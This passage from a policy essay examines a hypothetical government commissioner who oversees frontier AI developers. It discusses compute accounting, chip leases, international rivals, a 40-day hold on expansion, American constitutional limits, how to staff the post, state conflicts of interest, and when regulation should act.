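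Even the training share covers many activities. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but that only about a tenth went to the final training runs of its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share for final runs was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. A commissioner who reviewed only final runs would miss most of this spending.

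The government could let a developer lease more chips on condition that it used them only to serve customers. The condition would be easy to enforce for some chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when Amazon or Microsoft serves a developer's models from its own cloud, the developer may not control the chips and so can't move them to research. The commissioner could leave such contracts alone. For other chips, she would need records of who used them.

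The condition would have to specify the users as well as the kind of computing. An Anthropic engineer who asks Claude to design an experiment is using inference to do AI research, and METR thinks this kind of help is the main reason for the company's acceleration. A rule that allowed unlimited inference would not restrict this help. But even if the developer reserved its new chips for outside customers, those customers' payments could fund its next training run.

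The invented design would have to make the monthly reports on compute compulsory. According to Globaia, a website that summarised METR's report, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

### Rented chips and foreign rivals

EDF can't move a reactor abroad, but a developer that loses one data centre can look for another. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Some owners of the rest will rent it out. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Google and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

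A law can handle this by applying to the developer instead of the building. A lease in Norway would count the same as one in Ohio, and the law could cover subsidiaries and joint ventures that the developer controls.

A monitor's veto could not stop a competitor in another country from building more. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), concedes that a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs international verification. Governments may refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, and no government can easily prove that it has no hidden chips.

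Slowing the leader might still slow some of the companies behind it. Denain and Wu explain that a follower can copy what works and skip many failed experiments. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If the leader stops producing new models, followers have less to copy. But the evidence that followers catch up this way is thin. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits a company that needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

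An international agreement is more feasible than it might seem because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett adds that slowing AI development would require largely the same mechanisms as halting it. A commissioner's records could therefore help a government prove its restraint to other governments, but only if they had agreed to something similar.

### Three models in four months

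Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 40-day hold in the invented design would last about as long as the time between finishing one of these models and the next.

That comparison only sets a minimum for how often a developer's plans change. Smaller changes, such as new practice tasks in the middle of a training run, are presumably much more frequent, but there is no public count of them. A fixed delay also holds back more progress as development speeds up. If Anthropic really is improving twice as fast as before, 40 days now contain as much progress as 80 days did then.

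A developer's revenue also depends on timing. Dean Ball argues in his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasted four months, a 40-day delay would use up a third of it. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in short delays. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) is also sceptical of new AI regulation, but considers short delays for safety tests a reasonable compromise.

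The invented design solves much of this problem with its separate 72-hour pause for training runs. Notices of changes to a run are harder to manage. If engineers added new tasks every week, the commissioner would get about fifty notices a year for one continuous programme, and she might stop reading them closely. The plan could instead list categories of change that are approved in advance, so that the developer would have to give notice only of exceptions, such as tasks that give a model access to the internet.

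### What the American Constitution would allow

The French state can direct EDF because it owns the company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have private shareholders. Private companies can also face limits on investment, as the cap on Wells Fargo shows. But unlike a bank, which needs a licence to operate, an American company can train a model without one. The leading court cases concern other industries, so they are only a guide to how a court might decide a dispute about a commissioner.

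The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court let the city forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without compensating the owner. The Court considered the economic loss, the owner's expectations as an investor and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A 40-day hold on an unsigned chip contract looks mild by comparison. A developer would have a better claim if an order left it paying for chips it couldn't use at all.

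Stationing a monitor on a developer's premises could cause more legal trouble than giving her a veto. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers. It distinguished this from safety inspections that a business accepts in return for a permit. Congress could rely on that distinction by requiring a licence for the largest training runs and making the monitor's access a condition of the licence.

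**Due process.** A company normally gets notice and a hearing before the government takes away its property, but the courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials stop dangerous mining at once and hold the hearing later. The commissioner's power to pause a training run for 72 hours resembles that one. However, the hypothetical design gives the agency head ten days to decide whether to extend the pause, and it leaves unclear whether the run may resume after the first three days. The law would be easier to defend if the run could resume while the agency head decides.

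**Appointments.** The President must appoint the most senior officials with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let department heads appoint lesser ones. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that no superior could review patent judges' decisions. A commissioner whose objections go to a Senate-confirmed agency head for review should avoid that problem. The outside evaluators are a greater legal risk. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding terms for the others. If a developer can't expand until private evaluators approve its safeguards, the agency should be able to overrule them.

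A developer might argue that a model is a form of speech and that stopping its training is censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is much less clear that this protection covers a model's weights, which no person writes, and a chip lease is an ordinary commercial contract. But if judges did treat training as speech, the design would conflict with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case and get a quick court decision. The design instead makes the developer prove that it kept its commitments.

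Congress could fix most of these weaknesses through the wording of the law. The speech argument is the hardest to prepare for, because it depends on how judges classify a model.

### People who could do the job

A monitor has to understand what she sees, as the missed corrosion at Davis-Besse showed. In AI, most people with that understanding work for the developers. Ball, a former White House official, wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI. He said the government had hired someone from the industry to run its AI testing centre and fired him within days, so higher pay alone would not have solved the shortage of expertise.

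Ball prefers government-licensed private auditors because they could pay more, buy compute quickly and invent new ways of auditing. Lorica agrees that public agencies will struggle to hire but warns about who pays private auditors. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

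Congress could exempt the commissioner's agency from the usual federal pay scales, as it has done for the main bank regulators. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest scholarships in return for public service, and careers that don't depend on later getting a job at a developer. These measures could produce a competent team in a few years, but they wouldn't give it the experience of building the newest models, which employees get every day and officials start to lose when they leave the industry.

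### The state as customer and rival

The minister who oversees EDF has no comparable French company to favour over it, but the American government buys from AI developers that compete with one another, and it uses some of the models it might want to restrict. The government's use of Mythos was one reason the White House opposed wider access to the model, and the Pentagon had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses. A president with a veto over chip contracts could punish a developer that refused military work and let a more cooperative competitor grow.

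The state's interests could also make the commissioner too lenient. If the armed forces want a model before China has one, officials may let a training run continue even though it breaks the safety plan. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-authors fear that a testing body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies. Barnett says governments might stockpile chips before a ban to keep developing AI themselves, which a commissioner posted to private companies would not see.

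Suppose two developers exceed their limits by 10 per cent in the same month. The commissioner objects to one but lets the other, which supplies the Pentagon, go ahead. Under the hypothetical design, she would have to record her reason, and the agency would publish it a year later. The law could also forbid her to consider government contracts, much as European law does not accept a state's financial interests as grounds for a golden share. A judge could then compare the two cases.

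That would catch clumsy favouritism. But an official who cites national security can often keep her real reason secret, and judges tend to defer to her.

### Acting early or waiting for release

Ball's case against holding models back is mostly about their users. He expects an enormous effort to patch software flaws, and argues that the defensive and economic benefits of AI require wide access. Developers also need to watch how people use a model to improve its safeguards. He thinks bad outcomes become more likely if only a few powerful institutions have the best models, partly because the federal government would be one of those institutions.

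These arguments apply most directly to limits on release. The damage from a veto over chips would be slower and harder to see. A security team short of capacity in 2028 won't know that an objection in 2026 was the reason. Ball also warns that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that developers can sell to the whole world, so unpredictable restrictions could set off a panic that spreads to energy and heavy industry. A published plan would reduce that risk, because investors could see in advance what might stop an expansion.

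Waiting until release creates a different problem, because officials can control training much more easily than they can contain a dangerous model afterwards. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A check at release would also have missed the unreleased models that Anthropic was already using in its research and that METR links to the company's faster progress.

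In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this choice an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour letting companies design their own precautions while the government verifies them and collects evidence for later laws.

A commissioner could likewise begin with a year in which she recorded her objections but could not enforce them. The agency could then compare her objections with what happened, and Congress would have some evidence before it gave her a veto. But at its recent pace, Anthropic might finish eight or nine more models during that year.
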